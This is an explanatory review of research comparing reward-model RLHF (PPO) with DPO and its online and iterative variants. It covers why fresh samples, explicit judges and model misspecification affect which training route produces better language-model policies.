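Other experiments kept the reward model and varied only the age of the samples. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained policies with PPO against a reward model and varied how many responses the policy wrote before each round of updates. With 64 responses per round, every update used samples from the current policy. With 256, later updates in the round used samples from an older version of the policy.

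The first experiments used artificial preferences about length, so that the true reward was known. When the preferred response was always the shorter one, the best policy was far from the reference policy, and fresher samples led to faster learning and better results. When the preferred response was the one closest to the average length, the reference policy was already nearly right, and the age of the samples made almost no difference. The advantage of fresh samples was clearest in a third case, where short responses were best and the preference data consisted mostly of truncated text unlike the reference policy's outputs.

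Tajwar and colleagues found the same pattern with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a more realistic set of instructions, using two simpler algorithms in place of PPO. They argue that real preference data usually resembles the first case more than the second, because labellers tend to favour responses much longer than those the reference policy writes. As a rule, then, fresh samples matter most when training has to move the policy far from where it started. A developer making small adjustments to a model that already writes good responses may need only fixed data.

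The samples don't have to be perfectly fresh. PPO could make eight updates on the same responses with no loss of quality, which the team attributes to PPO's limit on how far each update can go. A simpler method without that limit did best with two updates and worse with many more. These results, and Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling was harmless, suggest a developer can generate responses in moderately large batches.

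### New prompts as well as new responses

To measure how much unlabelled prompts help, Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, split a trained policy's error into three parts: mistakes in the learned reward, too few responses per prompt, and too few prompts. More preference labels reduce the first, fresh responses reduce the second, and extra prompts reduce the third. Adding responses and prompts takes more computation but no more labelling.

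The experiments used small decision problems, not language models. In one, each prompt was a list of 50 numbers with ten possible responses, and the reward model and policy were small neural networks trained on 50 preference pairs. The figures below are the distance from the best possible reward, so lower is better.

| Training | Distance from the best reward |
| --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.435 |
| Reward model, same prompts | 0.323 |
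| Reward model, 100 unlabelled prompts | 0.197 |
| Reward model, 500 unlabelled prompts | 0.186 |

Adding unlabelled prompts helped about as much as switching from DPO to a reward model, and 100 prompts helped nearly as much as 500. In a simpler problem, where the policy and the reward model used the same well-chosen features, the distance was 0.087 for DPO, 0.069 with a reward model and 0.065 with extra prompts. So the benefit didn't come only from the reward model's better design, though it was much smaller in this problem.

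Extra prompts help only if the reward model scores the responses to them accurately. PPO used extra prompts in the 2023 test on news articles and still did worse than DPO, so they don't guarantee an advantage for language models.

### Online DPO against PPO

Tajwar and colleagues also ran online DPO, using a reward model to rank the policy's responses. On the length tasks where the best policy was far from the starting policy, it learned faster and reached a better final result than either offline DPO or PPO. Where the best policy was close, all the methods did about equally well.

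Xu and colleagues tested a version of the same idea that samples less often, and found that PPO still did better. Their iterative DPO generates a large batch of responses, labels them, trains on them, then repeats from the new policy. On Anthropic's dialogues, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, a reward model not used in training scored DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. Fresh samples and a judge to label them therefore closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO. When GPT-4 compared responses directly, PPO beat offline DPO by 42% to 30% and iterative DPO by 36% to 28%, with the rest ties.

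Results on a safety dataset show more clearly how much a mismatch between the policy and the data can hurt. Starting from a model that had never seen the dataset, DPO produced safe responses only 55.4% of the time, against 99.5% for PPO. Supervised training on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised its figure to 71.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 99.9%, though the responses remained much less helpful than PPO's.

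Xu and colleagues' most striking results are on programming problems, where they didn't need a learned reward model. They ran each program against a set of tests and gave PPO a reward of 10 if the program passed all of them and 0 otherwise. The table gives the share of problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of five attempts.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
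| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

On a harder set of contest problems, the model trained with PPO solved 22.4%, compared with 15.2% for supervised fine-tuning and 3.2% for iterative DPO. The model trained with offline DPO, on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, solved none and wrote mostly meaningless code.

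The programming experiments didn't train a reward model, though these results are sometimes cited as evidence for using one. PPO and iterative DPO both used the tests to judge programs, so the difference must come from the update or from how fresh the samples were. For the first programming set, the base model wrote five programs per problem, and where all five failed, the team used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response. Many chosen responses were therefore ones the policy would hardly ever have written, and Tang and colleagues found contrastive training least effective in that situation.

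PPO's results also depended on its settings. With a batch of 64 responses, PPO lowered the score on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the estimates of how much better or worse each response did than expected brought the score back to 38.1%. A much larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one raised it to 44.4%. On dialogue, the same three changes raised the score only from 0.706 to 0.718. Poor settings can make PPO look far worse than it is on programming problems, but they are a weaker explanation for its poor results on ordinary text.

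### Why something still has to score the samples

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Shangmin Guo and colleagues (2024) ran online DPO with a large language model as the judge instead of a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Human evaluators preferred the results to those of both offline methods and standard RLHF. This suggests that fresh samples can be useful without a fitted reward model.

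It still relies on a judge, though. The judge is a large language model that can draw on information about good writing that no set of preference pairs contains, so some of the improvement may come from its judgement and not from the fresh samples. The same is true of much of the later work. *Just Say What You Want* (2024) notes that many iterative versions of DPO still need either a reward model or a strong model such as GPT-4 to label the new pairs. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), DPO improves steadily as the policy generates more responses per prompt, provided the rejected response is chosen from about two standard deviations below the average reward. But the method assumes a strong reward model, and errors in that model can make the result worse.

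A policy could replace the separate reward model only if its implicit reward ranked its own samples accurately. Tang and colleagues tested this throughout training and found that no policy, online or offline, could rank its own fresh responses significantly better than chance. The implicit reward had learned to separate the paired responses in the dataset, which differ in ways that two samples from the same policy may not. Training on such rankings would therefore mostly reinforce noise.

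Fresh samples therefore account for much of PPO's advantage over offline DPO. A small part of their benefit comes from controlling drift, which requires no scores. The rest depends on having a way to tell the policy's better responses from its worse ones. Tests can do this for programs, and a stronger language model can often do it for text. A developer who has only a fixed set of human comparisons must derive scores from them, usually by training a reward model.

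## Whether judging a response is easier to learn than producing one

Under the equivalence theorems, training with a reward model and training with DPO should lead to the same policy when both start from the same language model and use the same comparisons. In practice the reward model still helps, and researchers disagree about why.

One proposal is that judging responses well is easier to learn than writing them well. Most people can check a finished Sudoku in a minute, but solving one takes much longer. Computer scientists call this difference a generation–verification gap. Swamy and colleagues use the example of a maze. A model can learn to judge routes by learning only that those which reach the exit without crossing a wall beat all others, but to walk the maze it must learn the best direction at every junction. They argue that the same is true of preference data for language models.

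In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this. They prove that an implicit reward can judge responses well even if its policy can't produce any good ones, and they attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to their sensitivity to wording.

### Summaries with everything else held fixed

Swamy and colleagues trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same supervised checkpoint and trained on the same 92,900 preference pairs. Their designs differed only in the single layer that turns a language model into a reward model.

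The offline runs used ordinary DPO. In the online runs, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. The policy then trained on these pairs with the same DPO loss and the same settings. GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries on 600 test posts. Swamy and colleagues report these win rates, averaged over three runs:

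| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online training raised the win rate by about 6 points at both model sizes, with the same number of updates and no extra human labels. With 600 test posts, chance can move a single win rate by about 2 points, so the 6-point gap is probably real, while the difference between the two online rows for the larger model probably isn't. The gap also remained when the researchers scored the models on the training objective instead of using GPT-4o's verdicts. That objective combines the fit to the preference data with a penalty for moving away from the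 reference policy.

The comparison is cleaner than most, but the data were only loosely "online". The policy wrote all its summaries in one batch before training began, so they matched its current output less closely as it changed. The online pairs also matched the best of 25 summaries with the worst, while the original pairs had no such selection. The 25 summaries probably resembled one another, though, because the policy sampled at a low temperature.

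### Five explanations that fell short

Swamy and colleagues considered five other explanations for the gap. One was that fresh samples are valuable in themselves, which they rejected because scoring those samples with the reward model adds no information about people's preferences. Extra samples might still save computation.

To test this, they added posts from the supervised dataset, which nearly tripled the number of pairs for online training. The win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. The extra samples evidently helped little, but the first batch may already have provided most of the computational benefit. The result also suggests that unlabelled prompts help less with real summaries than they did in the small decision problems of Li, Xu and Yu.

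Poor regularisation doesn't seem to explain the whole gap either, since the KL penalty that Song and colleagues added to DPO didn't fully close it. SimPO, a DPO variant with no reference policy, also performs well. In the summarisation runs, offline and online training used the same regulariser, though it could still work better online because the pairs then come from the policy itself.

Xu and colleagues had argued that offline training faces a harder optimisation problem, but they compared DPO with PPO. Here, both sides of the comparison minimised the same loss.

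Another possible explanation is that reward models may make better use of varied data than policies do, since the Reddit comparisons include summaries from many policies. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset, with two summaries per post from the supervised model and GPT-4o choosing the winner. Offline DPO scored 56.8%, online DPO starting from the supervised model scored 58.8%, and online DPO starting from the offline policy scored 65.2%.

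They take the last figure as evidence that the reward model's advantage doesn't depend on varied data. When the offline pairs came from the policy's starting point, the reward model added only 2 points in the first round, compared with 6 before. The labels also changed, so the smaller gain can't be attributed to the source of the pairs alone, but it fits the earlier evidence that much of the gain comes from training on the policy's current outputs.

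The last of the five explanations was that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. To test it, the team compared three ways of scoring responses, all built from the same model: an ordinary reward model, a policy's log-probabilities without a reference policy, and DPO's implicit reward. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the reward model predicted the labels best and the implicit reward worst. The order was the same when each was used to pick the best of up to 25 new summaries. Reward models did generalise better, but they were already better on familiar data, and nothing so far explained why.

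### Learning the judge first

One explanation starts from the generation–verification gap. If good summaries are easier to recognise than to write, a fairly simple function can capture what people prefer, even though the policy that writes such summaries is much more complicated.

Swamy and colleagues argue that a reward model can need less data than a policy even if both are the same kind of network, with equally many possible settings to search through, because training favours some settings over others. In many experiments, large neural networks trained by gradient descent have learned simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network could represent either. Researchers have several competing theories for this, and the argument doesn't depend on which is right.

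On this view, the first stage of RLHF finds a simple reward that fits the labels, and the second finds the best policy for that reward. RLHF therefore considers only policies that are best for some simple reward, a small subset of those DPO has to choose among. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO would reach the same policy as RLHF if it were restricted to this subset, provided the networks can represent the solutions. They know of no practical way to impose this restriction except by training a reward model first.

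The theorem assumes, but doesn't show, that reward modelling favours simple rewards. To test this, the researchers varied the size of the reward model and used it to pick the best of several summaries. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model was nearly as useful to a 6.9-billion-parameter policy as a reward model the same size as the policy, and a larger reward model didn't noticeably help a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Making the policy larger did help. So a small network seems to be enough to judge summaries, but not to write them as well as a large one can.

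The evidence from mathematics looks different. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes language models trained to judge the answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. Training improved a 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by 10% but barely improved a judge the same size as the policy, and the small judge didn't improve the policy. A small network may be able to tell a good summary from a bad one but not to follow a mathematical argument.

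### Two tasks where the advantage should disappear

If online training has an advantage because judging a response is easier to learn than writing one, that advantage should disappear when the two are equally hard to learn. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways.

The first experiment made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries. These take little planning, so a model that can judge them well can almost write them well. GPT-4o wrote the pairs of summaries and picked the winners. The supervised model won 6.3% of comparisons, offline DPO 21.9% and online DPO 23.2%. Online DPO's gain of 1.3 points over offline DPO, on 6,000 test posts, is close to what chance could produce.

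The other test made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a hidden reference summary appear, in order, in the new one. A perfect judge would need to know the reference for every post, and anyone who knew it could copy it out, so judging is no easier than writing. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO 0.352. A second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, so there was a little room for improvement.

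Both results came out as predicted, whereas the researchers had already found evidence against each of the other explanations. But neither test isolates the cause. Limiting summaries to two words also leaves far fewer possible responses, so a fixed dataset covers them much better, and the coverage theory of Song and colleagues would predict a smaller gap too. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the reference, so it was probably inaccurate, and training against an inaccurate reward model wouldn't help under any theory.

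The explanation also implies that the gap should vanish with enough preference data, because the labels would eventually determine the policy as well as the reward. In the first version of the paper, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the team varied how much of the dataset they used. They suggest that summarisation needs far more data than they had. This is possible, but if so, the experiment didn't test the prediction.

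### Why an implicit reward has to look ahead

DPO also learns a reward, so if rewards are easy to learn, it isn't obvious why learning with DPO should be hard. Swamy and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 paper by the inventors of DPO, explain the difficulty by what the policy must learn for each token.

In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the reward to expect after taking a particular action and then acting well. For a language model, the action is the next token. With β at 1 and no reference policy, its value is

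Q(text so far, next token) = log of the sum of exp(r) over every response that begins this way

and the best policy chooses each token with a probability proportional to exp(Q).

Suppose that every response has two tokens. The first is X or Y and the second is 1 or 2.

| Response | Reward | exp(reward) | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 |
| X2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Y1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
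| Y2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |

A reward model reads a finished response and outputs its reward, shown in the second column. The policy has to choose X or Y as the first token, before the second token exists. The two choices have the same average reward, but the best policy picks X 61% of the time because the highest-reward response starts with X. Computing the Q-values, 2.13 for X and 1.69 for Y, requires the rewards of all four responses. For a summary of up to 53 tokens, the same calculation would sum over more continuations than any computer could list.

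When DPO fits the policy, it fits these token-by-token values. They add up to the right reward for the whole response, apart from a constant, so the policy and the reward are mathematically equivalent descriptions. But finding the policy from the reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, which is much harder than adding up logarithms to calculate the implicit reward from the policy. DPO skips the separate reinforcement learning stage, but on this argument it still has to learn what that stage would have computed.

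Reward models don't normally learn to predict how an unfinished response will turn out. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports that a standard reward model is close to chance when scoring unfinished responses. The paper's alternative method trains a model to make these scores consistent with later ones. On finished responses, that model generalised at least as well as the standard one. Learning some prediction therefore doesn't have to make a reward model worse at judging finished responses, although predicting one score at each point is still much less demanding than predicting a value for every possible next token.

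### A judge that cannot write

Razin and colleagues set out to explain why implicit rewards usually rank responses less accurately than explicit reward models do. An intuitive explanation is that raising a response's implicit reward means raising its probability, so the model seems to have to learn to write good responses in order to recognise them.

A policy's implicit reward can rank responses perfectly even if the policy rarely produces a correct one. Suppose every response to a task is either correct or incorrect. If we multiply the reference policy's probability of each correct response by exp(δ/β), where δ is a positive margin, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1, the new policy's implicit reward is exactly δ higher for every correct response than for any incorrect one. The ranking is then perfect, but the probability of producing a correct response has grown by a factor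 of at most exp(δ/β). If the reference policy succeeds once in a million attempts and δ/β is 2, the new policy succeeds at most about seven times in a million.

This construction reweights responses in the same way as the optimal policy under the RLHF objective when correct responses get a reward of δ and all others get 0. PPO with a perfect judge and the same β would therefore produce the same nearly useless policy.

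The theorem guarantees only that such policies exist. At the small values of β common in practice, it allows the success rate to grow enormously. With β at 0.01 and a margin of 0.5, the rate can grow by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, which could turn a very poor writer into an excellent one. Whether training produces a policy that can judge responses but can't write good ones therefore has to be tested by experiment.

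Razin and colleagues chose a task where checking is much easier than finding. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. To check a proposed route, one confirms that each step follows an existing link and that no point repeats. Nobody knows an efficient method for finding such routes in general, and none exists unless P = NP. The training data had 1,000 networks of ten points, each paired with one valid and one invalid route, and the language model had 1 billion parameters.

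| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on 200 new networks | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Valid routes written | Not applicable | 0 |

The implicit reward was the slightly better judge, but its policy didn't write a single valid route for either the training or the test networks. The policy had only one attempt per network in each of three runs, so the experiment could have missed a success rate of one in several thousand. That hardly affects the argument, because at that rate the policy would still almost never write a valid route, even though its implicit reward was 99.3% accurate as a judge.

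### Sensitivity to wording

If having to write responses doesn't make implicit rewards less accurate, something else must. Razin and colleagues examined how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of a new response.

To keep the mathematics manageable, they assumed that training changes only the last layer of each network. The layers below turn a text into a list of numbers, h, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. For an explicit reward model, the change in the new response's score is proportional to

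h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

where the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The score rises if the new response resembles the chosen one more than the rejected one, whether or not they share any words.

For an implicit reward, the change also depends on the tokens. Suppose that people prefer the reply "The film was excellent" to "The film was dull". Training raises the probability of "excellent" after "The film was". Probabilities must add up to 1, so "superb" can become less likely there, and the implicit reward of "The film was superb" can fall even though it means nearly the same thing as the preferred reply. In the extreme case of one-token responses, the researchers prove that an implicit reward has exactly chance accuracy on tokens absent from its training data. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if the lists of numbers capture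 their meaning.

A simple experiment showed an extreme case of the effect. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement in one of four phrasings, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. Explicit reward models and implicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly, including on new statements. The team then tested paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly". The explicit reward models still got every pair right, but the implicit rewards got only about 2% right. That is far worse than guessing, so training had taught them to rank the paraphrases backwards.

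This experiment used only 80 training prompts and a handful of phrasings, which makes it easy for a model to memorise words. Real preference data is much more varied, and the effect is smaller there.

### Paraphrase, translation and a change of subject

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained both kinds of judge on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat, or on 1,000 pairs of answers to maths problems. They used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For some tests, GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the chat responses. The table gives average accuracy, and guessing would score 50%.

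| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | The same pairs in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | The same pairs in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | Maths, from RewardBench | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Maths, from RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | Code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
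| Maths | New maths pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths, from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Code | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| Maths | New chat pairs | 48.7% | 47.5% |

Explicit reward models did better on chat in every form, but their lead was smaller on translations than on the original English pairs. This doesn't fit the wording explanation very well, because translation should be the hardest case for a judge that relies on particular words.

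When the subject changed, the implicit reward did as well as the explicit model or better in most tests, and it did better on code after both kinds of training. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. The RewardBench maths results are especially odd because the explicit model went from near chance to almost perfect, while the implicit reward moved in the opposite direction. Such large swings suggest that the good and bad answers in that set differ consistently in some feature of style, so these two rows may have little to do with judging mathematics.

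The team also ruled out two other differences between the judges as the cause of the gap. It remained when the explicit model used the representations of all the tokens in a response, as an implicit reward does, and when the implicit reward had no reference policy. A third kind of judge reads the response, answers the question "Is the answer correct?", and uses its probability of "Yes" as the score. Although it is an ordinary language model with its usual output layer, it behaved much like the explicit reward model, with 71.4% on new chat pairs and 66.6% on the paraphrases and translations. The important difference seems to be whether the score depends on the probability of the response's own words.

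Swamy and colleagues and Razin and colleagues both cite an earlier finding, by Lin and colleagues in 2024, that DPO's implicit reward generalises less well than an explicit reward model, especially to unfamiliar data. Yong Lin is also the second author of the paper with Razin, which adds the important exception for changes of subject.

Public benchmarks are harder to interpret. Swamy and colleagues note that explicit models led RewardBench when they wrote in 2025, but the leading models also trained on wider data than the average DPO policy. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can handle diverse preferences. On its pairs, the explicit model Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Llama 3.1 scores 68.0%, while an earlier explicit Skywork model built on the same Llama scores 64.7%. Scores can therefore differ by more than 3 points between judges of the same kind, so we can't tell from rankings of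 finished models how much the explicit form contributes. Even good explicit models still make many mistakes. The version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 picks the better of two responses 70.0% of the time and the best of a larger set 49.2% of the time.

### Where the two papers conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from measuring different things. Swamy and colleagues mainly try to explain why online training produces better policies. Razin and colleagues try to explain why one judge ranks responses more accurately than another, and they accept that a generation–verification gap may still separate the policies that DPO and RLHF produce. The Hamiltonian result supports that possibility, since the DPO-trained model was excellent at judging responses but useless at producing them.

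They do conflict over the accuracy of implicit rewards. Swamy and colleagues also use the generation–verification gap to explain this, arguing that an implicit reward fits held-out labels less well because it has to learn something as complicated as a model that writes responses. If so, the implicit reward should do poorly on Hamiltonian cycles, where judging a response is much easier than writing one. It did slightly better than the explicit one, so the argument fails as a general explanation of accuracy.

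Judging may still be easier to learn than producing when the responses are summaries. In the policy that Razin and colleagues construct, a token becomes more probable only if it noticeably raises the chance of a correct ending. While that chance is around one in a million, multiplying the weight of correct responses by 7.4 changes the probability of the next token by less than 0.001%. Almost all the implicit reward therefore comes from the last few tokens, when the route is nearly complete, so the policy can check the route at the end with little planning. By contrast, the supervised model already writes good summaries fairly often, so the first few words affect how good a summary is likely to be, and a policy that serves as an implicit reward model would have to look ahead from the beginning.

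The wording explanation accounts for the paraphrase results, which the other theory doesn't address, but its evidence comes from at most 2,000 training pairs, whereas the summarisation experiments used 92,900. With that much data, fewer words are new, and the problem may shrink. Also, if sensitivity to words were the main reason DPO produces worse policies, it should matter most for very short responses, as in the one-token theorem, but online training gained almost nothing on the two-word summaries.

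Razin and colleagues mention that explicit reward models may also have an advantage because they separate responses by wider margins, which makes reinforcement learning easier. Wider margins can't explain the results for summaries, because online DPO used only the order of the scores.

### Turning a judge into a writer

If offline DPO produces a policy that ranks responses well but seldom generates good ones, a second stage of training seems worthwhile. The policy would generate many responses, rank them with its own implicit reward, and learn from the rankings, without needing a separate reward model.

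The second stage would need a smaller β or a new reference policy, though, because a policy is already the best one for its own implicit reward under the original β and reference policy. If each round takes the latest policy as its reference and multiplies the odds of a correct response by 7.4, a policy that starts out correct one time in a million will be correct about 55% of the time after seven rounds. This assumes a perfect judge, perfect optimisation, and samples that include correct responses, which in the first round would take about a million attempts per prompt. Correct responses would probably be too rare for a second stage ever to get started on Hamiltonian cycles, but it could start at once on summaries.

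Swamy and colleagues reset the reference policy in this way when they ran online DPO on top of offline DPO. Their control, a second pass of offline DPO, kept the original reference. Some of online DPO's advantage (59.3% over 52.2%) may therefore have come from the reset, which let the policy move further from the supervised model.

Evidence is mixed on whether a policy can judge its own responses. Tang and colleagues found that implicit rewards ranked a policy's fresh responses no better than chance. In the summarisation experiments, using a DPO implicit reward to choose among a DPO policy's samples improved the win rate, but an explicit reward model ranked the samples significantly better. Language models can also find better responses by comparing their own directly, without an implicit reward. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which covers open-ended tasks such as creative writing, the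 response a model picked from two or more of its own beat the baseline more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of responses and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

A second training stage is justified when a policy can recognise good responses but can't reliably write them, provided it sometimes writes one. A separate reward model is justified only if it ranks the policy's new responses better than the policy itself can, as it did for summaries.

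### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Nobody has yet compared the policies that result when different kinds of judge rank the same fresh samples. An experiment could train an explicit reward model, an implicit reward and a yes-or-no judge from the same checkpoint on the same preference pairs. Each would rank the same new responses, and a separate copy of the same policy would then train on each set of rankings, with the same loss and reference policy. If the copies turned out equally good, the form of the judge would hardly matter, and the advantage over offline DPO would come from the fresh samples or the second stage.

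If the explicit reward model won, two further changes would help to show why.

| Change | If judging is simpler to learn | If wording is the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add paraphrases of every response to the training pairs | The explicit model keeps its lead | The lead shrinks |
| Make good responses harder to write but no harder to check, with the same vocabulary | The lead grows | The lead stays about the same |

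The second change would work well with puzzles. A developer could enlarge the networks in the Hamiltonian task step by step, starting with ones small enough for the policy to solve fairly often, and compare both the policies and the judges at each size. The first change is easy enough to try on ordinary summaries. Adding paraphrases to offline DPO's training data would also show whether sensitivity to wording worsens the policy or only the rankings.

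## When each route wins: limited models and limited data

Neither route is always better, even in theory. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows which one wins when a network is too limited to represent what it should learn, and when preference labels are scarce. The better policy is the one with the higher average true reward after subtracting the KL penalty.

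### Four cases with unlimited data

Suppose first that labels are unlimited, that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that every stage of training finds its best solution. Which route wins then depends on what the reward model and the policy network can represent. The reward model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the true reward, and the policy network is misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the best policy.

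A small example, adapted from Shi and colleagues' proofs, shows how large the differences can be. A prompt has three responses. A and B have a true reward of 1, and C has 0. The reference policy gives each response a third of the time, and β is 0.1. The untrained policy's value is 0.67. The best possible policy splits its responses between A and B and almost never gives C, and its value is 0.96.

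In this example, a limited network can only give C a score exactly halfway between those of A and B. This restriction applies to a reward model's scores and to a policy's implicit rewards.

| What is too limited | General result | RLHF in the example | DPO in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | Tie | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| The policy | RLHF is never worse | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| The reward model | DPO is never worse | 0.67 | 0.96 |
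| Both, in the same way | Tie | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both, in different ways | Either can win | – | – |

### When the policy is too limited

The limited policy can make C rare only by making A or B rare as well. RLHF, which has the true reward here, trains the policy to give A almost every time (B would do equally well). This earns the full reward of 1, minus a penalty of 0.11.

In the labels, A and B each beat C 73% of the time and split evenly against each other. Raising A above C in this policy lowers B below C by the same amount, which improves the fit to one set of labels and worsens the fit to another. The best compromise is to score all three equally, so DPO leaves the policy unchanged. DPO has to fit every comparison at once, but RLHF can make B less likely, because a policy that always gives A does well.

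RLHF can't lose in this case, since it finds the best policy the network can represent, but it may only tie. With β at 0.5, for example, the penalty is strong enough to keep RLHF's policy at a third each too.

Shi and colleagues also prove that online DPO doesn't always close the gap. In their proof, A and B each have a reward of 12, β is 1, and the policy can favour A over B only up to a limit. RLHF reaches a value of 9.9, while offline and online DPO both stay at the untrained policy's 8. Online DPO stays there even with PILAF, a way of sampling pairs designed to make it behave more like RLHF. With rewards this large, people prefer A to C more than 99.999% of the time, and they would still do so 99.97% of the time if the rewards differed by 8 points instead of 12. We can therefore learn very little from the labels about how much reward the policy loses by giving C.

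In the smaller example, online DPO escapes if people label the fresh pairs. As soon as A becomes slightly more common than B, the policy's samples pair A with C more often than B with C, and the best fit shifts towards A. The policy ends up giving A almost every time, as RLHF's does. So fresh samples can still help a limited policy, but they aren't guaranteed to.

DPO does no harm in these examples. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) object that Shi and colleagues' example depends on a symmetric reward, and give one where DPO makes the policy worse than before training. The policy has the same restriction, but the rewards of A, B and C are now 1, 2 and 0. If nearly all the labels compare A with C, DPO fits them by raising A's probability, which lowers the probability of B, the best response. With β at 1, B's probability falls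 from 33% to about 9%, and the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.85. With equal numbers of each comparison, DPO moves the policy in the right direction. The outcome therefore depends on which pairs the developer collected, even with unlimited labels. RLHF with an accurate reward can't lower the average reward.

Poor coverage isn't the cause, because the reference policy produces each response a third of the time. Song and colleagues' coverage guarantee for DPO also assumes that the implicit reward is accurate, and the policy being trained here can't represent an accurate reward.

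Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. A penalty limits these numbers to the part of the reward that would not change the policy under RLHF, at least while the policy stays close to the reference policy. In the example, AuxDPO can add 1.5 to both A and B. The policy then only has to fit the remaining −0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so it correctly favours B.

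In one experiment, Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on general chat data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. It answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. They didn't compare AuxDPO with PPO. AuxDPO needs no separate reward network, but its extra numbers fit labels that the policy can't, which is one of the functions of a reward network.

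### When the reward model is too limited

Moving the restriction from the policy to the reward model reverses the result. The reward model can't score C below both A and B, so its best fit is to score all three equally. This is the loss of information that Swamy and colleagues warned about. Because the scores are equal, RLHF leaves the policy unchanged. DPO's unrestricted policy can fit the labels exactly and reaches the best value, 0.96.

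When the reward model and the policy have the same restriction, they learn the same scores, so RLHF and offline DPO tie. Online DPO can then beat both. Shi and colleagues prove this with an example in which the rewards are 24, 12 and 0. RLHF and offline DPO reach a value of about 15.6, and online DPO reaches 20.3. But online DPO gets true preference labels for new pairs of responses, while the reward model learns only from responses that the reference policy wrote. A developer who kept collecting labels for the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did, might see a similar gain.

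If the restrictions differ, either route can win, sometimes for accidental reasons. In one proof, the reward model can produce only one set of scores, which happens to favour A, and RLHF beats DPO by 0.73 to 0.67. In another, the reward model is more flexible than the policy and fits the labels better, but it estimates the gap between good and bad responses as 2 points when the true gap is 1. RLHF then pushes the policy too far and does worse than DPO. The difference in value is only about 0.000005, so the example proves that DPO can do better even when the reward model is more flexible, but not that its advantage is ever large enough to matter.

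Real language models could fall into any of these cases. At equal size, the policy is more likely to be too limited, because it has to account for possible continuations at each token. But reward models are often smaller than the policy, as InstructGPT's was.

### When labels are scarce

Now suppose that both networks can represent what they need to, but only n preference pairs are available. Each response is described by d numbers, called features, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them. Liu and colleagues explain that learning the weights from preference pairs is a logistic regression on the differences in features between the two responses in each pair.

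If all d weights matter, the average squared error in the predicted reward gaps is at best of order d/n. But people may care about only a few features. Someone choosing a smartphone, for example, might consider only the price, camera and design. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) proves that if only k weights are non-zero, the error can fall to order k log(d/k)/n, even when nobody knows in advance which k they are.

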